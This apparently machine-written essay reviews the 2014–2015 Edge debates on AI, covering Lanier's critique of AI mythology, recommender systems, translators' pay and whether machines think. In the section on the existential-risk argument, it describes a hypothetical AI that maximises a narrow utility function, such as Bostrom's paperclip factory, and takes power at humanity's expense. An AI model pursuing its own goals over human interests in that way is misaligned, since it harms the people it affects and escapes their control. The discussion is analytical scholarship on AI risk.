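# The Edge debates on AI as a myth and on machines that think, 2014–2015

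## Edge and the public argument about AI in 2014

In November 2014 and January 2015, the website Edge published two collections of short writings about artificial intelligence (AI). The first began on 14 November with *The Myth of AI* (2014), a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, and grew as scientists and technologists commented. The second contained nearly 200 essays answering the question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Both appeared while the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were telling the general press that AI might destroy humanity.

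The 2014 exchange soon became a reference point. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, described it as broadly representative of the arguments GiveWell's staff had heard against worrying about AI. The staff were not neutral, since they found those arguments largely unconvincing, but they had looked for better ones by approaching senior computer scientists and attending a conference on the subject.

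### Edge and its two formats

John Brockman, a New York literary agent, founded and edited Edge. His clients have included Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker, according to *John Brockman*, a profile in the LittleSis database of influential people. Dennett and Pinker both answered Edge's 2015 question. The site grew out of the Reality Club, an informal circle that met in New York from 1981 to 1996, in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and investment banks. Brockman recalls in *About Edge.org* that members presented their work knowing the others would challenge it.

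The club's motto came from the artist James Lee Byars, who wanted to put the most sophisticated minds in a room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. In 1971 he telephoned the hundred people he thought most brilliant, and seventy hung up. Brockman had more success with email and the web. When the club moved online in 1996, its name stayed in use for the comments that invited members write on a published piece. In his introduction to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* Brockman remembers the writers Pamela McCorduck and Isaac Asimov discussing AI at the club's first meetings, which he dates to 1980.

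The Long Now Foundation notes that from 1998 on, Brockman also asked the whole circle one question each January. Earlier questions included "What is your dangerous idea?" and "What should we be worried about?" The answers appeared on the site and later as a book. Edge depended partly on donors, and the encyclopedia article *Edge.org* cites a 2019 BuzzFeed News report that Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, was by far the largest.

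The two formats produced different kinds of argument. In 2014 Lanier visited Brockman in San Francisco and talked for an hour without interruption, giving Brockman a video and a transcript. Brockman then invited comments of up to 500 words on the talk, or on anything else in what he called a very broad topic, so commenters could answer Lanier, each other, or the newspapers. For the 2015 question, each contributor wrote a separate short essay, and contributors did not reply to one another. The second collection is much broader, but one essay answers an objection raised in another only by chance.

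### What deep learning had just done

AI research had a history of large promises followed by disappointment and cuts in funding. By 2014 deep learning had revived optimism about the field. Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Each unit in the network takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. During training the program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

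The method was decades old, and according to Seth Lloyd, a quantum computing researcher at MIT, the main change was scale. In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Lloyd recalls that the networks of the 1980s had trouble telling a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5. Researchers said then that they needed far bigger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. They eventually got both and turned out to be right. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won the field's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By 2014 programs could caption photographs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the example of one that labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, and says that practitioners would not have predicted such performance five years earlier. Marti Hearst, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the progress in speech recognition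 would have been unthinkable ten years before.

These results drew attention because one general method was working on handwriting, pictures and speech, while engineers had long built a separate system for each. They also drew money, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that used deep learning in pursuit of general-purpose AI. Brooks and Hearst were looking at largely the same achievements as the people who were alarmed, but neither took them as a sign that machine minds were close. Brooks pointed out that the captioning program lacks most of what a person who could write that caption would know, and Hearst attributed the gains in speech to data, storage and fast networks.

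### From the first warnings to the book of essays

Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014) reports that he told CNBC on 17 June 2014 that he held such investments to keep an eye on what was going on, not for the return, and that he brought up *The Terminator*. Hawking had already signed a joint warning in May, according to *Hawking* (2014), from the bioethics news service Gènéthique. In June he said on American television that AI could be "a real danger in the not-too-distant future", a remark that International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* quotes. A CNBC article of 21 June covered both men, and Brockman cites it as an example of the coverage Lanier had in mind in November.

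Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in the summer of 2014, between those June reports and Lanier's talk. The book shaped the public argument about AI. Brundage (2015) observes in a review for the journal *Futures* that its structure follows the subtitle, covering how superintelligent machines might come about, what could go wrong, and what to do. Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a post that The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reproduces.

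By October Musk was using the technical vocabulary in his public remarks. In *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014), he described the danger as a machine that improves itself and has a harmful "utility function", a term from decision theory. He was less technical at an MIT symposium later that month, where he called AI "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon", and said that governments should begin to regulate it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported.

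Sceptics were publishing too. The blog Utopia or Dystopia listed several that November, including the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book unfavourably in *The New York Review of Books*, and Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher who thought talk of brain-like computers was hype. They objected to claims about the programs of the day, but none of them, the blog pointed out, held that human-level machines were impossible in principle.

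In a talk that went online on 14 November, Lanier argued that the mythology around AI does harm that the algorithms themselves do not. In his introduction, Brockman named Bostrom's book as part of what had put the topic "back on the table". He also reminded readers that the computer scientist Bill Joy had written about it in 2000, and the astronomer Martin Rees a few years later.

An accident then gave the page more publicity than the talk alone might have brought. Musk emailed Brockman privately, and the message appeared on Edge as a comment before Brockman took it down. *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next five years* (Benson, 2014) describes how a reader's screenshot reached Reddit. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote the message and had not meant it for publication, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in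 5 Years*. The text survives in a forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving, and that "something seriously dangerous" might happen within five years, or ten at most. The prediction is hard to assess because he never said what would count. The ten years ended in November 2024. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that humans would no longer be in control in another ten years.

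The first organised reply to the 2014 exchange came on 18 November from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) responded to comments by Pinker, the physicist Lee Smolin and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Later that month Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, added a comment on Edge in which he sided with those who were worried.

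Hawking's best-known statement followed on 2 December. When the BBC asked him about an upgrade to his speech system, which contained a basic form of AI, he answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). He reasoned that such a system could keep redesigning itself, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete (Zipkin, 2014, *Stephen Hawking*).

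Brockman quoted Hawking in the prompt for the 2015 question, along with Bostrom's "superintelligence" and the phrase "existential risks", and asked contributors not to write about science fiction films. In the same prompt he asked whether AIs would expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, and what kind of government they would choose for us. A contributor could answer any of those questions well without addressing Bostrom's argument, so the essays can't be treated as a poll on it.

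The essays were online by the middle of January 2015. That month the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released an open letter asking for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and several of the best-known deep learning researchers signed it, though GiveWell could not tell how many of the signatories had loss of control over machines in mind. The 541-page printed collection of the essays came out in October 2015.

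### The case in four premises

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A disaster that kills millions of people, but from which humanity recovers, is not existential in this sense. The case that AI poses such a risk comes down to four premises:

1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. It could come soon enough to prepare for now.
3. It could go far beyond people.
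4. Its goals could conflict with ours.

Human-level AI is a machine that can do about the full range of mental work a person can. Surveys need a definition that is easier to apply. In one that Bostrom helped to run, respondents were asked about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Both definitions concern what the machine can do, and neither requires it to be conscious.

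The second premise compares the years until such a machine arrives with the years it would take to make one safe. A person can think human-level AI is half a century away and still accept the premise, if the safety work would take long enough. This was MIRI's position. It expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did, but thought the safety problem was harder than managing climate change and likely to need several decades of preparation.

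A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Bostrom thought the climb from human level to superintelligence would probably be fast or moderately fast, though he did not rule out a slow one. GiveWell illustrates why it would matter by comparing humans with their hominid ancestors. Evolution had little time to separate the two, so the gain in intelligence may be small on an absolute scale. Yet it seems to have turned a mammal with limited effects on its surroundings into one whose decisions other species now depend on. If so, a machine might not need to be unimaginably clever for us to depend on its decisions in the same way.

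The fourth premise is the one that newcomers most often misread, because it has nothing to do with malice. It is usually stated with the idea of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which a decision-making system tries to make as high as possible. The system lists the actions open to it and estimates what each might lead to. It multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total:

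expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × score of the outcome)

An AI that scores plans by a rule gives no weight to anything the rule leaves out. Bostrom's example is an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If its rule counts only paperclips, a plan that turns the Earth into paperclips scores higher than one confined to the factory. This can happen even if the AI understands what its designers wanted, because it acts on the rule they wrote.

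This picture assumes a machine that plans and acts on the world in pursuit of a score. GiveWell, which took the risk seriously, thought it plausible that powerful systems of other kinds would come first and could change the problem a good deal before anyone built the dangerous kind.

Three of the four premises are only claims that something could happen, and the conclusion is only that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to justify work on it now. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to show that a premise is very unlikely, not just doubtful, or that the work would be useless or better left until later.

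People on Edge tried most of these routes. Smolin questioned the second premise, complaining that the worriers seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. Pinker questioned the fourth, asking why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. Others doubted that the subject deserved attention at all. The investor Roger McNamee had told CNBC that worrying about AI was "irrelevant" next to mass surveillance and unwinnable wars, and Lanier thought the fear distracted from the political problem of who controls dangerous devices.

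Bostrom's side felt that much of this criticism did not address their arguments. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) accused both critics of answering only a stock panic about evil robots. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, his answer to the 2015 question, complained that many senior intellectuals had not heard of the recent work and kept bringing up novels and films. These complaints seem fair as a defence of the book but less fair to the critics, since most of the public had heard about the subject through Musk, who talked about demons and the Terminator. MIRI also acknowledged that some of the commenters might be answering arguments they had heard from other people.

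## Lanier's case that AI is a myth

Jaron Lanier thought the whole conversation was "askew", and he did not single out one of the four premises to reject. He thought the people who feared a machine takeover and the people who welcomed one had both accepted the same bad story.

Lanier separated two things called AI. One is a set of techniques, such as programs that recognise faces. He had worked on these as chief scientist of a company that Google bought to get into the field, and he called them wonderful and useful. The other is the myth, a story in which the techniques are steps towards a new creature that will be superior to us and may take over. His thesis was that "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms", and he spent most of the talk on the harms he thought the myth did.

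Lanier seems to have accepted that human-level AI is possible, although the word "myth" suggests otherwise and he called AI "a fake thing". Utopia or Dystopia notes that in a *Vanity Fair* article of the same month, he thought humanlike machines likely by around 2100. He objected to the way people talked about the programs of 2014.

### What counts as AI

Lanier complained that the subject is hard to discuss because the usual vocabulary has no separate words for the techniques and the story. Kevin Kelly did not think the confusion mattered. At the end of *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, a post on his blog The Technium that he first wrote as a reply to Lanier, he argues that people reserve "real" AI for whatever machines cannot do yet. Once a machine can do something, they call it machine learning or something else. Kelly concludes that AI in this narrow sense is always in the future,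 and will remain a myth even when everyone uses it all day.

Lanier had heard something like this before, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied on Edge to his claim that the whole enterprise of AI rested on an intellectual mistake. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that a sceptic can dismiss any achievement by pointing to goals that researchers have not yet reached. He concluded that AI is "inherently the set of problems we have not yet solved".

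Kelly's forecast now looks wrong, since people readily call chatbots AI. He thought the public gives machines too little credit, but his reply did not address Lanier's worry that companies claim too much for them by giving a name and personality, such as Siri or Cortana, to a service that depends on a great many people. Kelly later used the word "myth" himself in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, but there it refers to the belief, mistaken in his view, that machines will become far smarter than we are.

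### Promising too much

The first harm on Lanier's list is the "AI winter", the name for the field's periodic cuts in funding. He argued that the story tempts people to promise too much, such as a car that drives itself everywhere or a program that can fully hold a conversation. When the promise fails, funders leave, startups crash and careers end. He concluded that the field would be better off without the story, and said this criticism was not unusual.

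Lanier's case has some historical support. In a comment on Utopia or Dystopia, a former student of the head of the RAND Corporation's machine translation project recalls that the US government spent heavily in the 1950s and early 1960s on translating Russian by computer. The government stopped in the mid-1960s, when a good result seemed to be getting further away.

But nobody can reliably tell in advance which promises are overpromises. One of Lanier's own examples was conversation. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) describes an interview in which Lanier noted with amusement that chatbots now write fluent defences of his ideas, having been trained on so much text about them. He was right about the programs of 2014, but anyone who promised conversation that year was early rather than wrong. There has been no AI winter in the twelve years since.

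Lanier had a related complaint about "premature mystery reduction" in brain science. We do not know how the brain represents most kinds of thought, and he argued that scientists who pretend otherwise raise hopes they can't meet and confuse the young researchers who ought to be working on what is still unknown. His example was the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that had upset some neuroscientists for this reason. The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan also thought the brain was poorly understood. In remarks that Utopia or Dystopia quotes, he said that its deep principles would take decades or even hundreds of years to understand, and that "we have no idea" how neurons store information.

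Some people argue that we'll understand everything soon because knowledge is growing exponentially. Lanier replied that even if you're accelerating, you can't predict when you'll arrive unless you know how far away the goal is. This is a good argument against confident predictions, including those of a long wait. It matters less for AI than for neuroscience, because engineers may not need to understand the brain to build a machine that does the same work.

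### Measuring taste or steering it

Lanier's most original argument concerns recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films, books or partners on the basis of what other people chose. It goes roughly like this:

1. A recommendation system learns what people like from the choices they make.
2. On a site that has recommended things for years, those choices are partly responses to earlier recommendations.
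3. There is no population that the system has left alone, to serve as a comparison.
4. So nobody can tell how far the system measures people's tastes and how far it steers them.

In an invented example, a site offers two films, A and B, and 1,000 people each choose one. Tastes split evenly, but the site has put A at the top of the page, and 40 per cent of visitors take whatever is at the top. So 400 people watch A because of its position. The other 600 follow their own taste, 300 to each film, and the site's log records 700 views of A and 300 of B. The log would show the same totals if everyone ignored the layout and 70 per cent of people preferred A. A system that learns from this log can't distinguish the two cases, and its forecast that most people will choose A comes true in both.

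The site could find out by showing 100 visitors a page with no recommendation. About 50 would choose A if tastes split evenly, and about 70 if people really prefer A. But suppose years of seeing films like A at the top have given some visitors a taste for them, so that 60 of the 100 now choose A. The site would attribute all 60 choices to taste, although only 50 visitors would have chosen A without the site's influence. Lanier wanted an "observatory" for observing people the system had never influenced, and a test like this does not provide one.

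Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop with communities of 100 artificial users. They had set the users' true tastes, so they could compare the results with those tastes, which nobody can do with real customers. When a system learned from choices it had already influenced, the users behaved more alike but got no more out of what they chose. Repeated retraining made their behaviour even more alike. So the mechanism can work as Lanier described, though a simulation can't show how strong it is on a real site.

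He singled out Amazon as a site where there was "no way to know". But there was a way, which Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* on browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014, just before his talk. In their example, a shopper who comes for winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat but might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks exaggerates the recommendation's effect.

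To get round this, they looked for products whose own traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. Flat traffic meant that interest in the recommended product had not risen independently, so they could attribute the extra clicks on it to the recommendation. They found more than 4,000 such products and estimated that at least 75 per cent of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them. That looks more like measurement than manipulation, at least over a short period, though earlier recommendations may have shaped what the shoppers wanted.

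Sharma and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Belluf and others on a Latin American shopping site. For a month in 2012, the site gave recommendations to some of its 600,000 test users and none to the rest. The users who got them viewed 5 to 9 per cent more pages. The trial took place two years before Lanier said that recommendation was "too universal" for such a comparison.

Lanier had a different complaint about Netflix, that its recommendations mainly distracted viewers from how little there was to stream, like a barker outside a theatre. He did not blame the company for that, but he thought recommendation algorithms in general were "vastly, vastly overrated". Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, offer a way to check that claim. They modelled the choices of two million Netflix users and tested the model against an experiment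 that randomly varied what the site recommended. They estimate that replacing the current system with a list of popular titles would cut viewing by 12 per cent, while replacing it with the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut it by only 4 per cent. By those figures the older algorithm, roughly the one Lanier knew, would produce about 9 per cent more viewing than a popularity list, which is a useful but modest gain.

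The same model speaks to his main question. Zielnicki and colleagues asked why a person who gets a recommendation for a title is likelier to watch it than an average person who doesn't:

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The person was already likelier to watch it | 51.3% |
| A recommendation has some effect on anyone | 6.8% |
| It has a larger effect on the people the system picks | 41.9% |

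About half of the difference therefore comes from existing taste, and very little comes from simply putting a title in front of people. The 41.9 per cent could be good service, since these people would enjoy the title and might not have found it, or it could come from steering the people who are easiest to steer. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it. The study measured how much people watch, and the researchers declined to make precise claims about how much better off viewers are.

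Some evidence counts against the idea that the simulations are growing more alike. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, Netflix kept one group on a slightly older version of its recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. But both groups had a recommender, so the experiment can't show what people would watch without one.

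Even a well-run experiment can leave it unclear whether a recommender system is measuring people's tastes or steering them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to help people get more sleep by promoting clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some viewers too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. Those viewers' response to the campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. The system was measuring an existing taste more accurately, but it was also keeping people on the platform at night, which the campaign was meant to prevent.

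Lanier was right that a company can't separate people's taste from the influence of recommendations using its ordinary records, but he was wrong that it has no other way to do so. However, the experiments don't include people who have never been exposed to recommendations.

### The translators behind the machine

Lanier said the matter became serious with translation. For three decades, he recalled, researchers had looked for a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. The idea was reasonable, and the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on the structure of language encouraged it, but nobody could make it work. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded instead by collecting a huge number of human translations, matching them phrase by phrase, and applying the matches to new documents. The results were imperfect but usable, and they delighted Lanier.

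Lanier objected to what happened to the translators. Automatic translation works only because people supply examples. Slang and current events change, so the services have to collect new examples every day from millions of translators who don't know about it. The companies don't pay for these examples, while the translators' pay and prospects decline. Lanier concluded that such services take income away from the people they depend on, and that an economy can't go on like that if more and more work follows the same pattern.

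Lanier expected two objections. The first is that new technology always ruins somebody, and nobody wants to rescue the buggy whip industry. He replied that cars don't need buggy whips, but translation software still needs translators. The second is that translators are paid in kind, through the free and cheap services that big data makes possible. He replied that a free service doesn't help when you are ill. A musician who lives from gig to gig loses the day's income if a child gets sick, and people invented employment, savings and property to get through times like that.

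The reply about buggy whips depends on how many new examples the software needs, and Lanier gave no figures. If a company could rely mostly on old translations, the translators would be more like the whip makers than he allowed. They might still deserve payment, as a matter of fairness, for what they had contributed, but his warning about an economy that can't sustain itself would be much weaker.

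### The comparison with religion

Lanier thought that technical people who had rejected traditional religion were rebuilding it without noticing. In his account, they expect an end of days, a threshold they call the singularity or superintelligence. A being then gains supreme power and runs the world, and we are supposed to regard it with terrified awe. Lanier also saw a priesthood in this new religion. He said that in the past, people gave up power and labour to serve a deity when they were really serving the elite who spoke for it, and he imagined someone telling workers to build pyramids for the god. He thought translators were in a similar position, because they supposedly help "the AI" but in fact enrich whoever owns the biggest computers.

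None of this shows whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. People predicted the destruction of the world for thousands of years before anyone built a nuclear weapon, and those old predictions did not make the weapons any less dangerous. The resemblance can explain why people might believe in superintelligence without good evidence. That is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, which Lanier mostly didn't do. He doubted that progress was leading anywhere predictable, and he used a thought experiment about killer drones to argue that the device matters more than the software controlling it. He did not discuss why a capable machine might have goals that conflict with ours.

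The comparison also fits people who say, in Lanier's paraphrase, that humans had their chance and should now hand the Earth to the machines. It fits Bostrom and MIRI less well. They thought a machine might gain enormous power, but they treated this as an engineering failure to prevent, and Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. They were also not obviously the priesthood, since they did not run the big computers. Lanier was blunter about his own industry in the later interview that Boran describes. He said that a young man who is very well paid and thinks he is the centre of the universe will naturally think he is making God, and admitted that he had been much the same at 20.

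A bigger weakness is the link between the story and the harms. Overpromising does seem to follow from the story, because the story is more or less what people promise. But Amazon labels its suggestions "Customers who bought this also bought", so shoppers can see that they come from other shoppers, and Amazon still has the problem of separating shoppers' tastes from its own influence. Lanier also compared the translators with recording musicians, photographers and investigative journalists, who had lost income too, without anyone needing to believe that an AI was doing their work.

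Low pay in the language professions can also have causes unrelated to AI. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), by a doctoral researcher, describes poor pay and insecurity among interpreters in British public services and links these problems to how those services outsource the work.

Lanier could answer that a friendly persona makes it easier to forget the people behind the service, and so easier not to pay them. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that companies would pay them if everyone remembered them.

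### Paying for the data

If business practice is the main cause, the obvious remedy is to pay the people who contribute the data. Lanier's later work has concentrated on this idea, which he calls data dignity. He has worked at Microsoft since 2006, according to an UnHerd interview with him. In 2023 he published "There Is No A.I." in *The New Yorker*, and UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises a talk in which he presented the same argument. Lanier proposes to think of a large AI model as a collaboration among the people who provided its text and images, rather than as a participant that works with us, which is the usual view. A "provenance" calculation would then estimate which people's contributions had most influence on a particular result, and payment could be based on that estimate.

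Lanier was still making the case in June 2026. Boran reports that Lanier compared a language model to Wikipedia, except that its contributors are less visible and had far less choice. Lanier also argued that problems such as security and made-up answers would be easier to handle if companies traced them to the human material in the model. Boran is sympathetic but observes that describing AI this way changes nothing technically. It therefore can't answer the worry about existential risk. A system built entirely from human work could still do something that none of the contributors wanted.

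His prediction about translators' pay looks broadly right, although the evidence is thin. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with four translators, reports that written work which once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters now commonly pays 150 to 200, or less. The older rate was for high-end work in 2017, so the comparison may exaggerate the fall. Agencies have been cutting rates since 2024, and many now offer translators less money to correct machine drafts. Beginners struggle to get any experience. But one of the four, who runs a company specialising in medical work, can charge 8,000 yuan for a day of top-level interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. The pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China also reduced demand, and four interviews aren't enough to separate those effects from AI's.

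*AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, covers a speech in which Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing, cited national figures from a 2026 industry survey. The translation industry's output shrank in 2025, but the total leaves out many technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people working in translation was still growing by 0.9 per cent a year, to nearly 6.9 million. Lanier had expected live interpreting to disappear soon, once Skype could do it, but 73 per cent of clients in the survey still wanted interpreters in person, compared with 52 per cent who wanted AI translation.

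The survey supports Lanier's claim that translators are still needed, but their work has changed. Companies deliver nearly 30 per cent of jobs by machine alone, and for about 40 per cent they have a person correct the machine's output. People get paid for those corrections, even if badly. If much new human translation starts as a machine's draft, future systems will learn partly from the output of earlier ones, which is the same problem Lanier saw in recommendations.

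Data dignity may not provide translators with a living. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, but that direct sales of machine translation were only an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025. If the sellers gave all of it to the translators and interpreters in China alone, each would receive about $200 a year. The sales figure excludes general AI subscriptions, which may bring in much of the money, but translators would have to share that revenue with everyone else whose writing and pictures went into the models.

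American courts have treated training data as a copyright matter, and the main question is whether training is "fair use", copying that US law allows without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges sided with AI companies in June 2025, although one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle whether training generative AI is fair use. The combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

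The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. But the claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, and the judges in California had treated training itself more leniently. Copyright also protects the rights holder, who for a commercial translation is often the client rather than the translator. Lanier's proposal would pay people according to how much their work influenced a model's answers, and neither the rulings nor the settlement requires that.

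## What "thinking" means and whether the danger depends on it

Lanier complained that people used "AI" to mean both a set of techniques and a story about them. The word "think" in Edge's 2015 question was similarly ambiguous. A person who captions a photograph of a baby performs a task, understands what a baby is, and has the experience of seeing one. In people these occur together, but a machine might write the caption without understanding the picture, or understand it without experiencing anything.

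Contributors often said that machines do or don't think without saying which sense of the word they meant. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote, in a three-sentence answer, that he did not believe thinking machines existed or would exist in the foreseeable future, and that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant. The cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen, who works on semantics, thought the word hardly mattered. Machines were already trading shares and steering cars, and he considered whether to call that thinking "merely a matter of semantics". The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2015), in *What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer*, repeated an old line that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim.

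They may be right about the word "thinking", but several contributors drew conclusions about the danger of AI from what machines understand or feel, and those arguments need separate answers.

### Performance without competence

Rodney Brooks blamed the confusion on what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called "suitcase words", words into which we pack many meanings so that we can talk about complicated things in shorthand. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, thought that "think" and "intelligence" were both words of this kind. His argument goes roughly like this:

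1. When a person performs a task well, we can usually assume the wider competence that goes with it.
2. A machine can reach the same performance by a method that does not bring the competence.
3. Because we use the same words for both, we credit the machine with the competence too.
4. So we greatly overestimate what machines can do, now and in the next few decades.

Brooks's simpler example was chess. The programs of 2015 beat every human player by searching a huge tree of possible moves, but such a program, he wrote, does not even know that it is playing something called chess. It could not give a reason why a move was good, except that the move led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options. A human player can generalise about types of moves and teach them to somebody else.

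His other example was a program that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person can see that the baby fills the middle quarter of the picture, but the program could only give each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby. It could not tell that pixels at opposite edges can't both be part of the same baby. It might have learned to detect something like an eye or a foot without learning how eyes and feet fit together. It might therefore label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, while a person would recognise the collage at once. The program was also useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up or change its diaper.

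Brooks concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". He compared them to seeing better car engines and deciding that warp drives would arrive soon.

The argument works well against anyone who infers a coming machine takeover from a clever caption, but it does not support Brooks's expectation that human-level AI will take centuries. Brooks said that researchers were trying to add focus of attention and a consistent sense of space to deep learning, and that nobody had any idea how hard this would be. He also recalled that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the weight-adjusting procedure behind deep learning, had no future. If nobody knows how hard the remaining work is, Brooks needs some other reason to expect it to take centuries.

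### Shallow concepts and old algorithms

Other contributors made related complaints. Lloyd (2015), in *Shallow Learning*, wrote that he had hoped deep learning would reveal something about truth, beauty and love, until he found out that "deep" referred to the number of layers. He called the method informationally broad but conceptually shallow. Gary Marcus (2015), a psychologist, said in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* that learning to detect a cat from 10 million video frames is a long way from understanding what a cat is. But he saw no barrier in principle to machines thinking, since "carbon isn't magical".

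Bart Kosko, an engineer at the University of Southern California, denied that machines think. He wrote in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* (Kosko, 2015) that they "approximate functions". A calculator turns a 9 into a 3 when someone presses the square-root button, and a trained network turns a picture of your face into a 1.

One of his examples is k-means clustering, a method from the 1960s that sorts data into groups. Suppose we want two groups from the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10. The program starts with two arbitrary centres, say 1 and 2, and puts each number with the nearer centre, so 1 is alone and the others are together. Then it moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives 1 and 7. The number 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it changes groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and after that nothing changes. The program has found the obvious groups,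 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, and no step looks much like thought.

Kosko said much the same about backpropagation, which he dated to the 1970s or earlier. He thought the real advance was in the speed of computers. Brooks disagreed, saying that deep learning also depended critically on new scientific ideas. Both turned out to be partly right. Today's language models still learn by backpropagation on far faster computers, but most use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It relies on a mechanism called attention, and Brooks had listed focus of attention among the things deep learning still needed.

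Kosko inferred from this that the algorithms, being mostly additions and multiplications, are unlikely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world". This does not follow, because the machine in Bostrom's argument takes the action with the highest expected utility without waking up. Kosko meant to reassure readers by describing machine learning as "calculating some sums and then picking the biggest sum", but that description also fits Bostrom's machine well.

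### French fries and human chauvinism

The computer scientist David Gelernter (2015) argued in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?* that computers would never think. No computer can produce french fries by calculation, he wrote, because being french fried is a physical state of a potato and a computer only produces information. He argued that happiness is likewise a physical state of a person. He concluded that a computer can't have a mind, because a mind needs feeling as well as reasoning.

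Gelernter's argument depends on whether happiness is more like frying or more like arithmetic, since a simulated fryer cooks nothing but a simulated calculator gets the right answer. He assumes his conclusion by defining happiness as a state of a person. Even if he is right about happiness, that doesn't make anyone safer. He accepted that computers can imitate important parts of reasoning and can make attached machines do physical things, though he refused to count those physical actions as the computer's accomplishment. A computer that runs a fryer can still burn someone, whichever machine is credited with the frying.

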